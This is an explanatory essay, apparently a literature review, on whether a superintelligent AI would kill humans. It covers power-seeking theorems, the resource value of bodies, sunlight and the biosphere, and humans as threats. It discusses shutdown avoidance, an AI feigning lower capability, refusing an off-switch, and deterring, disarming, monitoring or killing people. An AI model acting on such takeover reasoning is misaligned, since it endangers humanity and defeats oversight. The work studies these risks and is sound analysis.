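Gallow argues that having more choices can be quite different from being safe or powerful. In another of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans start with a round of roulette, so if Sia commits to a plan at the start, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

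He also doubts that killing humans would give Sia more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on Sia. And an act can be more likely than its alternatives but still very unlikely. People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

A reader of the draft objected that, in a long enough series of decisions, most random desires would favour gaining technology and resources early, because these give Sia more control over the world later. Gallow answered that more plans start with gaining power, but that those plans also leave more to chance. He didn't know which of these opposing effects would be stronger.

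The reader replied that Gallow's result about pairs of acts doesn't tell us how Sia is likely to begin. Given two complete plans of a million steps each, only one of which starts by improving Sia's technology, Sia may well be equally likely to prefer either. Even so, the best plan for almost every set of desires could start by improving technology. The reader also proposed a case without either of Gallow's two effects. In this case, the world is fully predictable and Sia always has the same number of actions available, but each action can change the world ten times as much after the upgrade.

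Whether Sia would choose the upgrade in that case depends on how we sample its desires. If we assign a value to each complete history independently, as Gallow does, the best history is no more likely to begin with the upgrade than with any other first move, since equally many histories follow each one. The reader's conclusion requires desires with more structure, so that large changes to the world tend to matter more than small ones. Many familiar goals, including making paperclips and curing cancer, have this structure. But requiring it means assuming something about what the agent wants, and the thesis was supposed to work without such an assumption.

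### When power predicts behaviour

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He uses decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events that end in outcomes. A strategy for getting through a tree gives each outcome some probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power in his sense if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

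Tarsney also imagines an agent with random goals, but he assumes less about them than Gallow does. His agent maximises expected utility, so it scores every outcome and picks the strategy with the highest average score. He treats all outcomes alike and rules out no pattern of scores, except that he gives zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally. He doesn't assume that the scores are independent.

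He then compares several ways in which one situation, X, could give an agent more power than another, Y:

| What X offers | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | It is more likely to choose X than Y |
| Y's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | It is almost certain to choose X |
| More lotteries than Y, but only after we relabel the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose X, but may be no likelier |
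| Room to improve in every direction, after relabelling | It is more likely to choose X than Y |

Survival roughly fits the top row. A destroyed agent has no choices left. If an agent could get the same result as destruction by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it everything that destruction would, plus other options. Money and computing power are closer to the second row because they can help with almost anything.

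Gallow complained that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents will give up for power. An agent that is almost certain to prefer a more powerful position will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals. His proof relies on a pair of options. With ten outcomes, for example, the first option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and splits the remaining 75% equally among the other nine.

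An agent that would accept any outcome except one disaster prefers the first option, which rules the disaster out, while the second leaves a risk of about 8%. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of about 11%. Which option offers more useful power therefore depends on whether the agent would accept many outcomes or only a few.

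Real choices often involve this sort of trade-off, which limits what we can predict. But the problem shrinks for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

The atoms argument is mostly about systems that might have such an opportunity. Tarsney thinks most expected utility maximisers in that position would be tempted to seek power, unless they had to give up a lot to do so or their prospects were already very good without it. If AI systems instead face many strong competitors, as powerful people do today, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what they will do.

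Power for an AI system also doesn't always mean less power for everyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. In his sense, each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power must become at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the formal study of this to others.

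### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs much more than the theorems provide. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realization:** Some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
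- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad works for a salary and has plenty of uses for money, but he writes that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks one reason so few people try to take over the world is that most don't find the prospect appealing.

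The third claim is demanding, and someone could worry about AI without accepting all of it. Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to cause concern. But the theorems don't give such a probability for real systems, because it would depend on where those systems' goals come from.

Thorstad focuses on the result by Turner and colleagues. He objects that avoiding shutdown would help to explain why people couldn't stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that the system would try. Power in Turner's sense just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which would be equally useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

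A defender could turn to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorems are about taking resources and include a condition on how much the agent cares. Thorstad's 2026 paper leaves their model aside, though he criticised it in a 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The comparison with bank robbery is weaker against their agent, because Thorstad doesn't rob the bank out of care for other people, and an indifferent agent has no such reason to refrain.

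In this model, an indifferent agent takes the resources if they are valuable enough and nobody can stop it, however much harm that does. A defender can use this result to argue from the claim that resources are useful to the claim that taking them would lead to catastrophe, but only by assuming the indifference that premise 5 was meant to establish. Thorstad argues that nobody has given good grounds to expect misalignment that extreme. Whether to expect it depends on how developers train AI systems.

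He also tries to show that counting options proves too much. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the left branch at the fork leads to ten such states instead of to A, the highest of the 13 rewards is on the left in 10 cases out of 13, so most goals favour Dreamland over the outside world.

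If this reasoning is sound, we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it fails because a sensible agent would see little difference between the many ways of counting sheep, then we also shouldn't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

A defender's best answer is probably to stop relying on relabelled outcomes. An agent that stays in the outside world can count sheep or do nothing there if it wants to. Ignoring some complications, staying outside gives it everything that Dreamland or shutdown would, as in the top row of Tarsney's table. Adding more sheep to Dreamland does not affect this argument.

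That answer works for survival, but it is much harder to extend to disempowering humanity. An agent that removes people can no longer do things with them, such as trade or work together, so neither removing people nor keeping them offers everything the other does. Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely, if ever, fit the top two rows exactly.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but he doesn't think he is merely lucky that nobody swapped them. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values will favour a crime, yet he is hardly any more likely to commit one.

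Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial answer by considering only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, and that each is equally likely. If the agent never had to choose between shutdown and staying on during training, we can't infer from those rewards which it would prefer. At the fork, all 24 ways of distributing the rewards would still be possible, and 18 of them would favour going right. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that, under their assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

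The weak point is the assumption that all the remaining goals are equally likely. A child who has learned not to steal toys at nursery will probably apply the lesson to shops, even if nobody has ever mentioned them. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to generalise in a similar way, and thinks it would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. The theorems can't settle whether he is right, because they don't model how a system learns its values.

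## How much are human bodies and the human habitat worth as resources?

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an indifferent agent takes resources from a region if it gets out more than it puts in and can use the surplus elsewhere. Whether the human world meets that condition depends on physical quantities, which are easy to estimate roughly.

An AI system could use up humans or their habitat in four ways. It could take human bodies as raw material, which is the possibility the atoms sentence describes, but it matters least of the four. It could burn all living things as fuel. It could put the sunlight and land that people depend on to other uses. Or it could build industry so fast that the heat and waste make Earth unlivable, even if it had no use for anything people have.

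### Bodies and the living world

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) uses hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of all living things, measured in carbon because organisms differ in how much water they contain. The total is about 550 billion tonnes, give or take a factor of 1.7. Plants account for 450 billion tonnes and humans for 0.06 billion, which is about one part in 9,000 of the total and roughly the same as termites.

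Other sources hold far more carbon than human bodies do. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000) asked how fast tiny self-copying robots could consume the biosphere (all living things on Earth), and he listed the planet's carbon stores. The air holds about 520 billion tonnes, nearly 9,000 times as much as all human bodies, and coal deposits hold 10 to 20 trillion. Most of the rest of a human body is oxygen and hydrogen, which are abundant in the oceans. But Freitas points out that living matter is a concentrated source of carbon, at about 23% by weight compared with 0.03% for ordinary rock, and that it also contains energy.

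He puts that energy at about 10 million joules per kilogram. A 60-kilogram person therefore holds 600 million joules, or about 170 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car some 900 kilometres. All living things on Earth together contain 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which is 23% of their weight. They therefore weigh about 2.4 trillion tonnes and hold roughly 2 × 10^22 joules.

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it, though he warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years. This is about right on land. Bar-On and colleagues place 470 billion tonnes of the biosphere's carbon on land, which works out at 14 kilograms of living matter, or 140 million joules, per square metre. Freitas estimates that a square metre gets at most about 10 million joules of visible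 sunlight in a cloudless eight-hour day, so the ratio is 14. If we instead count all the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, averaged over the globe and over day and night, the ratio falls to about 5. Soares's figure is far too high at sea, where there is so little living matter that burning it would yield less than a tenth of the energy in a day's sunlight.

One reader of the essay objected that the biosphere took a long time to store this energy and can only burn once, whereas sunlight keeps coming. Another answered that an AI system might as well burn it for a quick boost and then add solar panels. The boost would be worth most at the start. All the energy in the biosphere would run present-day civilization for nearly 40 years. The sunlight reaching Earth delivers that much in about 38 hours, and the sun emits that much in about 60 microseconds.

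Using living matter to build things is less attractive than burning it. Freitas assumes that turning a kilogram of it into tiny machines would take about 100 million joules, ten times what the kilogram yields as fuel. A system that used bodies as building material would need to get most of the energy elsewhere.

### Sunlight and land

The sun shines in all directions, and very little of its light hits Earth. By the time the light gets this far, it has spread over a sphere with a radius *D* of 150 billion metres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius *R* of 6.4 million metres, so its share is:

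π*R*² ÷ 4π*D*² = (*R* ÷ 2*D*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output. If an AI system built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the sun, leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collected by the same fraction, as Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Without the gap, Earth would freeze, so an AI system could kill everyone without attacking them directly.

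Mercury alone contains enough material to enclose the sun, although a reader of Soares's essay doubted that the whole solar system did. Spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, Mercury would form a layer more than a millimetre thick. Building the shell would be a separate problem, and nobody knows how long it would take.

Keeping people alive takes much less power than the sunlight Earth receives. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or one part in 220,000 of that sunlight. This counts only the energy in their food. Plants capture less than a thousandth of Earth's sunlight, so growing the food with ordinary farming would take roughly half a percent of it, and the planet needs the rest to stay warm. The 800 gigawatts would be enough for people who lived in a heated shelter and ate food made by very efficient machines.

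Land could run short long before anyone builds a Dyson sphere. *The industrial explosion*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, roughly estimates that Earth could support 10^14 humanoid robots, or about 12,500 for every person, if they ran on 5% of its sunlight and used 100 watts each. To supply that much power, solar panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the globe, an area equal to most of Earth's land.

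People have already done something similar to other species. Bar-On and colleagues report that the world's plant biomass is about half what it was before civilization. Hardly any of the people who cleared the land did so out of hostility to plants.

### Heat from fast industry

In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a much more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Pollution and greenhouse gases could contribute to that damage, but even perfectly clean industry produces heat.

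Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) explores what this means for Earth-like planets where energy use keeps growing exponentially, up to the point where they lose their liquid water. A simpler calculation gives the scale of the problem for Earth. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and has to radiate all of it back into space, along with any heat that machines add. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Earth's surface now averages 288 kelvin (15°C), so:

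new temperature ≈ 288 × (1 + added heat ÷ 1.2 × 10^17)^(1/4)

| Heat from machines (watts) | Compared with human energy use today | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 | The same | 0.01°C |
| 10^15 | 50 times | 0.6°C |
| 10^16 | 500 times | 6°C |
| 10^17 | 5,000 times | 47°C |

The real warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, set the limit for Earth at about 10^15 watts and considered that fairly generous. At 10^17 watts, the average temperature would be above 60°C, and hardly anyone could survive outdoors.

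Today's energy use would have to double a little over 12 times to reach 10^17 watts. *The industrial explosion* estimates that robots that build more robots might at first double in number about once a year, and that the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks or days. If energy use grew at the same pace, Earth would become lethally hot in about 12 years with yearly doublings, or in about three months with weekly ones.

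These figures support Christiano's comparison. An industry producing 10^17 watts on Earth uses less than a billionth of the sun's output and would have to double another 32 times to use all of it. If this growth happened on Earth, the heat would kill people long before the sky went dark.

Solar panels on the ground mostly use light that would have warmed the ground anyway, so the heat limit applies mainly to nuclear power, burning fuel and energy sent down from space. An AI system that used only solar panels would be limited by the shortage of land instead. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), waste heat is strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation, but Freitas notes that reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could reduce this heat. He thought expanding into space was the only lasting way around the heat limit.

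The extinction story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book ends with the heat problem. *Book review if anyone builds it everyone dies* recounts how fusion plants multiply until Earth is too hot for humans but not for factories, and the oceans boil away as coolant. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the ending as their best guess at what is physically possible. Boiling the oceans would take around 3.6 × 10^27 joules, as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in 650 years, and would need a far larger industry than the one that first made the planet too hot for humans.

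### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano guesses that an AI system could increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion by killing humans. He thinks sparing them would hold the system back mainly by delaying it, because keeping Earth livable means growing more slowly. He guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and thinks views like MIRI's, on which AI progress is extremely fast, would imply only hours or days. He calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error by comparison.

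An ambitious system would lose very little by waiting a month. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep passing out of reach, so a civilization that sets out later can get to fewer of them, but this happens over billions of years. A month is about 8 trillionths of 10 billion years, so a month's delay should lose very roughly that share of everything within reach, which falls inside Christiano's range.

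Ryan Greenblatt comes to a similar conclusion in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would reduce the resources AI systems eventually have by well under a billionth.

The share of resources needed to spare humans depends on what the system preserves. Greenblatt thinks that even protecting Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the available resources. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take less, and keeping them only as whole-brain emulations would take less still, perhaps a trillionth or less. A system with a very faint preference for keeping humans alive might therefore still destroy nearly everything around them.

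Both sets of numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort. The estimates also depend on the system being able to wait without losing much. If its industry doubles every week, a four-week pause leaves it with a sixteenth of what it would otherwise have had. Without rivals, it would reach any given size four weeks late and lose almost nothing in the long run. In a race with another AI system, that gap could mean losing everything. Greenblatt accepts that sparing people could require a large sacrifice in such a race, or for a system that cares far more about the near future than the distant one. Christiano likewise thinks that a few days' lead could win one AI system a much larger share of the total resources.

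### Why a tiny gain still counts

Soares argues, both in his essay and in his paper with Benson-Tilsen, that an indifferent agent could use both Earth and the asteroids. He is replying to a common conclusion from numbers like these, that an AI system would leave Earth alone and mine asteroids instead. The agent's decision to use the biosphere would depend only on whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract.

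Yudkowsky makes the same point using the example of Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. Earth's share of the sun's light corresponds to $77 of that fortune. Arnault would never notice the loss of $77, but he would send it to someone who asked only if he wanted to.

Soares's rule doesn't account for machine time. A machine collecting biomass can't build solar panels at the same time, so an industry short of machines would use its best energy sources first. Human bodies, at 170 kilowatt-hours each, would be a low priority, especially if people ran away or fought back. But this is only a reason to delay harvesting people, and the industry's heat could kill them in the meantime.

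Because a system would gain so little from using humans and their habitat as resources, very small preferences determine whether it spares them. Suppose a system tries to get the largest possible share of the reachable universe, and sparing humans means giving up a billionth of the total. If it doesn't care whether they live, it takes the billionth. If it values their survival as much as a millionth of the total, sparing them is worth a thousand times what it gives up. An equally slight dislike of humans would give it a reason to kill them even if their atoms were useless.

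Christiano considers this the crux and criticised Soares for not engaging with it. Soares answered that his essay covers only a truly indifferent AI, and that showing real systems would be indifferent takes a further argument. He believes that getting an AI to care about people even slightly is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full.

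## Why would humans count as threats, and would that mean killing them?

An AI system would gain very little by using people as resources, but it could lose far more if people stopped it from reaching its goal. The threat humans pose may therefore be the more important half of the argument, though Bostrom was less sure of it than of the resource half.

People could threaten the system by switching it off or retraining it, by fighting it, or by building a second superintelligence with different goals. Being switched off is a danger to a system that runs on its developers' computers, and a fight is a danger to one that people could still defeat. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares accepts that humanity alone might have no chance against a superintelligence. He gives more weight to the danger of people building a second one, because it might be a match for the first.

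### The rival superintelligence

Surviving humans could build a rival system that takes a large share of everything the first system wants. Suppose the rival would take half of the reachable universe, and the first system would otherwise lose a billionth of the total by keeping people alive, which is the top of Christiano's range. If the chance that survivors build such a rival is more than two in a billion, the first system's expected loss to the rival is larger than its other losses from sparing people.

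The prospect of a rival also creates the deadline that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The first system might do better against humans if it prepared for another year, but by then it could be facing an equal. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that a coalition of superintelligences would have the same motive. Once its members had agreed how to divide resources, they wouldn't want a newcomer to demand a share. The balance of power among superintelligences that some people hope for would therefore leave them with a reason to stop humans from building more.

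But this is a reason to stop people from building AI systems, and a superintelligence might be able to do that without killing anyone.

### Four ways to deal with a threat

| Response | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring | The system threatens to retaliate, so people choose not to act | A single group that ignores the threat can be enough |
| Disarming | The system takes away weapons, chip factories and data centres | People may rebuild them |
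| Monitoring | The system watches people and stops dangerous projects | The watching has to continue for as long as people are around |
| Killing | Nobody is left to act | People fight back, and the system loses whatever they supply |

Killing people takes the least effort when the system doesn't need them, it can win quickly, and guarding the survivors would take a lot of resources or be unreliable. Soares thinks this situation is likely. He argues in a footnote that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them closely enough to catch every attempt to build a competitor while some of them try to defeat the monitoring.

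Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion. Another commenter pointed out that several superintelligent police for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the people alive. The police would be more copies of the software and robots that the AI civilization already used everywhere else.

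Rough numbers support this for a system that has spread through the solar system. If each of 8 billion people had ten AI guards, and each guard ran on 100 watts, about what a human body uses, the guards would need 8 trillion watts. That is about one part in 50 trillion of the sun's output. But it is about 40% of the power humanity uses today, so a system that had only just taken over the world's power stations would struggle to spare that much.

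It might not need so many guards. With present methods, building a superintelligence takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so a system that controlled the chip factories and data centres could ignore what most people were doing. This strategy would be less reliable if people found ways to build powerful AI with ordinary computers.

A weaker AI system may therefore have more reason to kill people than a stronger one. Christiano thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak system to win, and that such a system might also carry out threats to make people back down. Suppose guarding people leaves a 1% chance that they stop the system, while killing them leaves a 0.1% chance. Sparing them then lowers its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, about nine million times as much as a one-in-a-billion loss. A slight preference for keeping people alive could lead a strong system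 to spare them, but it would not outweigh a loss this large.

A system that is too weak will lose a conflict with humans. One commenter on Soares's essay thought the first AI system that tries to wipe out humanity may well be unable to do it. The most dangerous system is one that is strong enough to win but too weak to guard the survivors without much effort. The prospect of a rival makes this case more likely because it gives systems a reason to act early.

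### Would the two sides make a deal?

A system that might lose a war, or win it only after heavy losses, could prefer to negotiate. Political scientists have a standard theory of why rivals negotiate or fight, which *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* traces to a 1995 paper by James Fearon. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to divide them roughly according to their strength. Rational rivals fight mainly when they have private information about their own strength or resolve, or can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

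The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, imagines a war in which the winner takes everything that survives. If the AI side wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, both sides prefer a deal to war whenever the AI side's share is between:

*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

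The gap between these two limits is always *d*, the share that the war would have destroyed.

| AI side's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | What humans get in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 1% | About 1% to 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | About 0.01% to 0.02% |

Humans get a smaller share as the AI side grows stronger. But if the two sides are dividing the reachable universe, even 0.01% of it is 100,000 times the billionth that might be needed to spare people. The AI side could therefore give up very little in a deal that lets everyone live, as long as it would lose something by fighting. Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AI systems that are vastly stronger than humans. He compares such systems to people stepping on anthills, who have no need to bargain with the ants.

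Even when both sides would gain from a deal, they may disagree about who would win a war. For example, the AI side might think it has a 99% chance of winning while humans think they have a 50% chance. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI side will demand at least 79% of the total and humans at least 40%, so no division can satisfy both.

Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between humans and AI systems. The two have never fought a war, and scores on AI tests are little help in predicting who would win one. Many people may also refuse to believe that they could negotiate with an AI system. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) adds that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, even a system with good intentions may have a reason to appear less capable than it is.

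Trust may be even harder to establish because AI systems are likely to keep getting stronger. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year, and war would permanently reduce the resources available each year by a fifth. Fighting now is worth 40% of each year's resources to humans. From next year on, the AI side would need to offer them only 8% to avoid war. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would do better to fight now if they expected the arrangement to last three years or more.

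The AI side could promise to stay generous, but humans couldn't hold it to that promise later. It could also foresee a human attack and strike first. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that preventive wars, which a country starts before its rival grows stronger, share a mechanism with pre-emptive attacks. Soares's argument about a rival superintelligence reverses the roles, because the AI system is ahead for now and humans can't easily convince it that they will never build something to overtake it.

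Some agreements also change the balance of power directly. If an AI system lets people install an off-switch, it has less power in every later negotiation. Goldstein compares the off-switch to strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, whose high ground gives a military advantage to the side that holds it.

### Can trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a way to make peace credible through law. At present, AI systems are property, and their owners may delete or retrain them at will. Salib and Goldstein count this as an attack if it permanently stops a system from pursuing its goals. They illustrate the result with made-up payoffs:

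| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI system doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A contract not to fight doesn't help either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

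Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People could then give an AI system computing time in exchange for a new vaccine, for example, and courts could enforce the bargain. In their model, every exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

Whether trade is worth more than a surprise attack depends on how long trade is likely to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally only raise the number of exchanges needed. But if there is a fixed chance after each exchange that trade will end, the expected total cannot exceed 3 divided by that chance. Once the chance is above 0.06%, the total stays below 5,000 and a surprise attack is worth more. With one exchange a day, that is about a 20% chance per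 year that trade ends. Even when trade is worth more than an attack, a side that expects the other to attack still does best by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein think humans could remain useful trading partners long after AI systems surpass them at every task. They accept that trade would not protect humans from a system that had nothing to fear or gain from them.

Mohseni's model shows how this protection could disappear. An AI system that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if:

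share of resources humans need < AI's dependence on humans + damage humans could do

Both terms on the right are fractions of what the AI system could produce at full capacity. Suppose that people need 10% of all resources, that the system would lose 5% of its output without their help, and that people could destroy another 3% in a conflict. The two losses add up to 8%, which isn't enough to offset the 10%. If the system's output grows tenfold and people can still do only the same amount of damage, the 3% falls to 0.3%.

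This condition fails if people end up worse off than before, which can happen without anyone dying. Mohseni also agrees that people would lose nothing to a system that could achieve its goals without taking anything of theirs. He advises setting up ways to bind AI systems to future terms while people can still halt the development of more powerful ones.

In an exchange that partly inspired *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai debated whether peace with AI systems would require shared values. Barnett argued that it would not, because standard economic models assume that rivals care nothing for each other and still predict that they will usually settle. Dai replied that groups who consume much more than they produce have often been killed or lost their property, as landlords did after communist takeovers. He thought humans would be in a similar position among powerful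 AI systems.

### Wars between AI systems

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is a conflict among the AI systems. The short delay needed to spare people, which matters very little in peacetime, could decide a war. If industry doubles every week, a system that falls three days behind to protect people will face an opponent with about a third more machines, or eight times as many if industry doubles every day. People could die in such a war even if neither side considered them a threat.

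He also thinks weak AI systems might kill many people during a takeover, or that AI systems might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth into a giant data centre. He considers all these possibilities more likely than a completely indifferent system killing people for their resources.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources. If one AI system gained a decisive lead, any contest would end quickly, and he suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it would be to gain such a lead.

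Several evenly matched AI systems would also have reasons to settle with each other, since war would harm them. They may have ways to build trust that humans lack. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that they might verify each other's commitments with interpretability tools, which reveal what is happening inside a model. One commenter on Soares's essay thought AI systems could agree to divide the universe among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiations. Another doubted that they would find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans. A third noted that European colonial powers fought each other constantly while conquering other peoples.

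If AI systems reached an agreement, none of them would need to race, which would remove the pressure that worries Christiano most. But the agreement wouldn't protect people if the systems still saw them as a threat.

### Would the killing stop partway?

John Clark Levin expects an AI takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He thinks it unlikely that AI systems would kill billions of people as a side effect of rapid industrial growth and let the rest live. He argues that people who learned this growth was about to boil the oceans would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI systems or give them a reason to exterminate humanity.

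For billions to die without such a fight, the system would have to disarm everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but not enough to mind when its factories killed them later.

Levin adds that armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. He also compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that humans go extinct or only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die, considerably more than Greenblatt does.

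The argument about resistance is strongest for a system that takes over slowly or could still lose. A much more powerful system might disarm people before they could organise, then guard them with as few resources as Christiano expects. A war also differs from a plane crash because the winner can accept a surrender.

Goldstein gives a reason to doubt that the fighting would stop there. He argues that wars stay limited when both sides recognise the same boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians of their own to protect, and people may be unable to attack data centres inside cities without killing the residents. One remedy he suggests, adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish in advance a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster the AI side would lose if it attacked that city.

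## If sparing humans costs almost nothing, would an AI system do it?

Suppose an AI system has taken over and people can no longer threaten it. Sparing them would mean giving up perhaps a billionth of the resources it could eventually have, or less. Some people who want faster AI development conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone, because the solar system is so large.

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky answers those who argue that an AI would spare humans because doing so would take so few of its resources. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion and could easily afford to give away $77, but whose wealth gives him no reason to do it. Even if Arnault spent his money on random things at $77 each, he would go broke before he had bought three billion of them. There are far more things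 than that to buy, so he would be unlikely to pay for any particular one.

Several readers thought Arnault was a bad example. One commenter estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity, which is 1.3 million times $77. Another pointed out that people would only be asking the AI system to let them keep something they already have, not to give them a gift. A third thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

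Arnault might, but these objections are all about what he wants, and Yudkowsky's point is that his wealth doesn't determine that. The analogy shows that the size of the solar system isn't enough reason to expect an AI system to spare humans. It doesn't show whether an AI system would want people to survive or have some other reason to keep them.

### Could people pay their way?

One possible reason is trade. People who hope for this often cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

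| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Without trade, Freedonia needs 18 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 8 to make 30 buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania needs 30 and 20, or 50 in all. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours, while Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries end up with 30 of each, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

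The trade works because, in the time each country takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Any exchange rate between those two figures benefits both sides, and here a hot dog trades for 2 buns.

But this calculation only compares trading with leaving each other alone. Freedonia gains one hour from trade, but if it could easily seize Sylvania's fields and save two hours by farming them, it would do better to seize them. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the land could be worth more to the newcomers than anything its inhabitants would produce for them.

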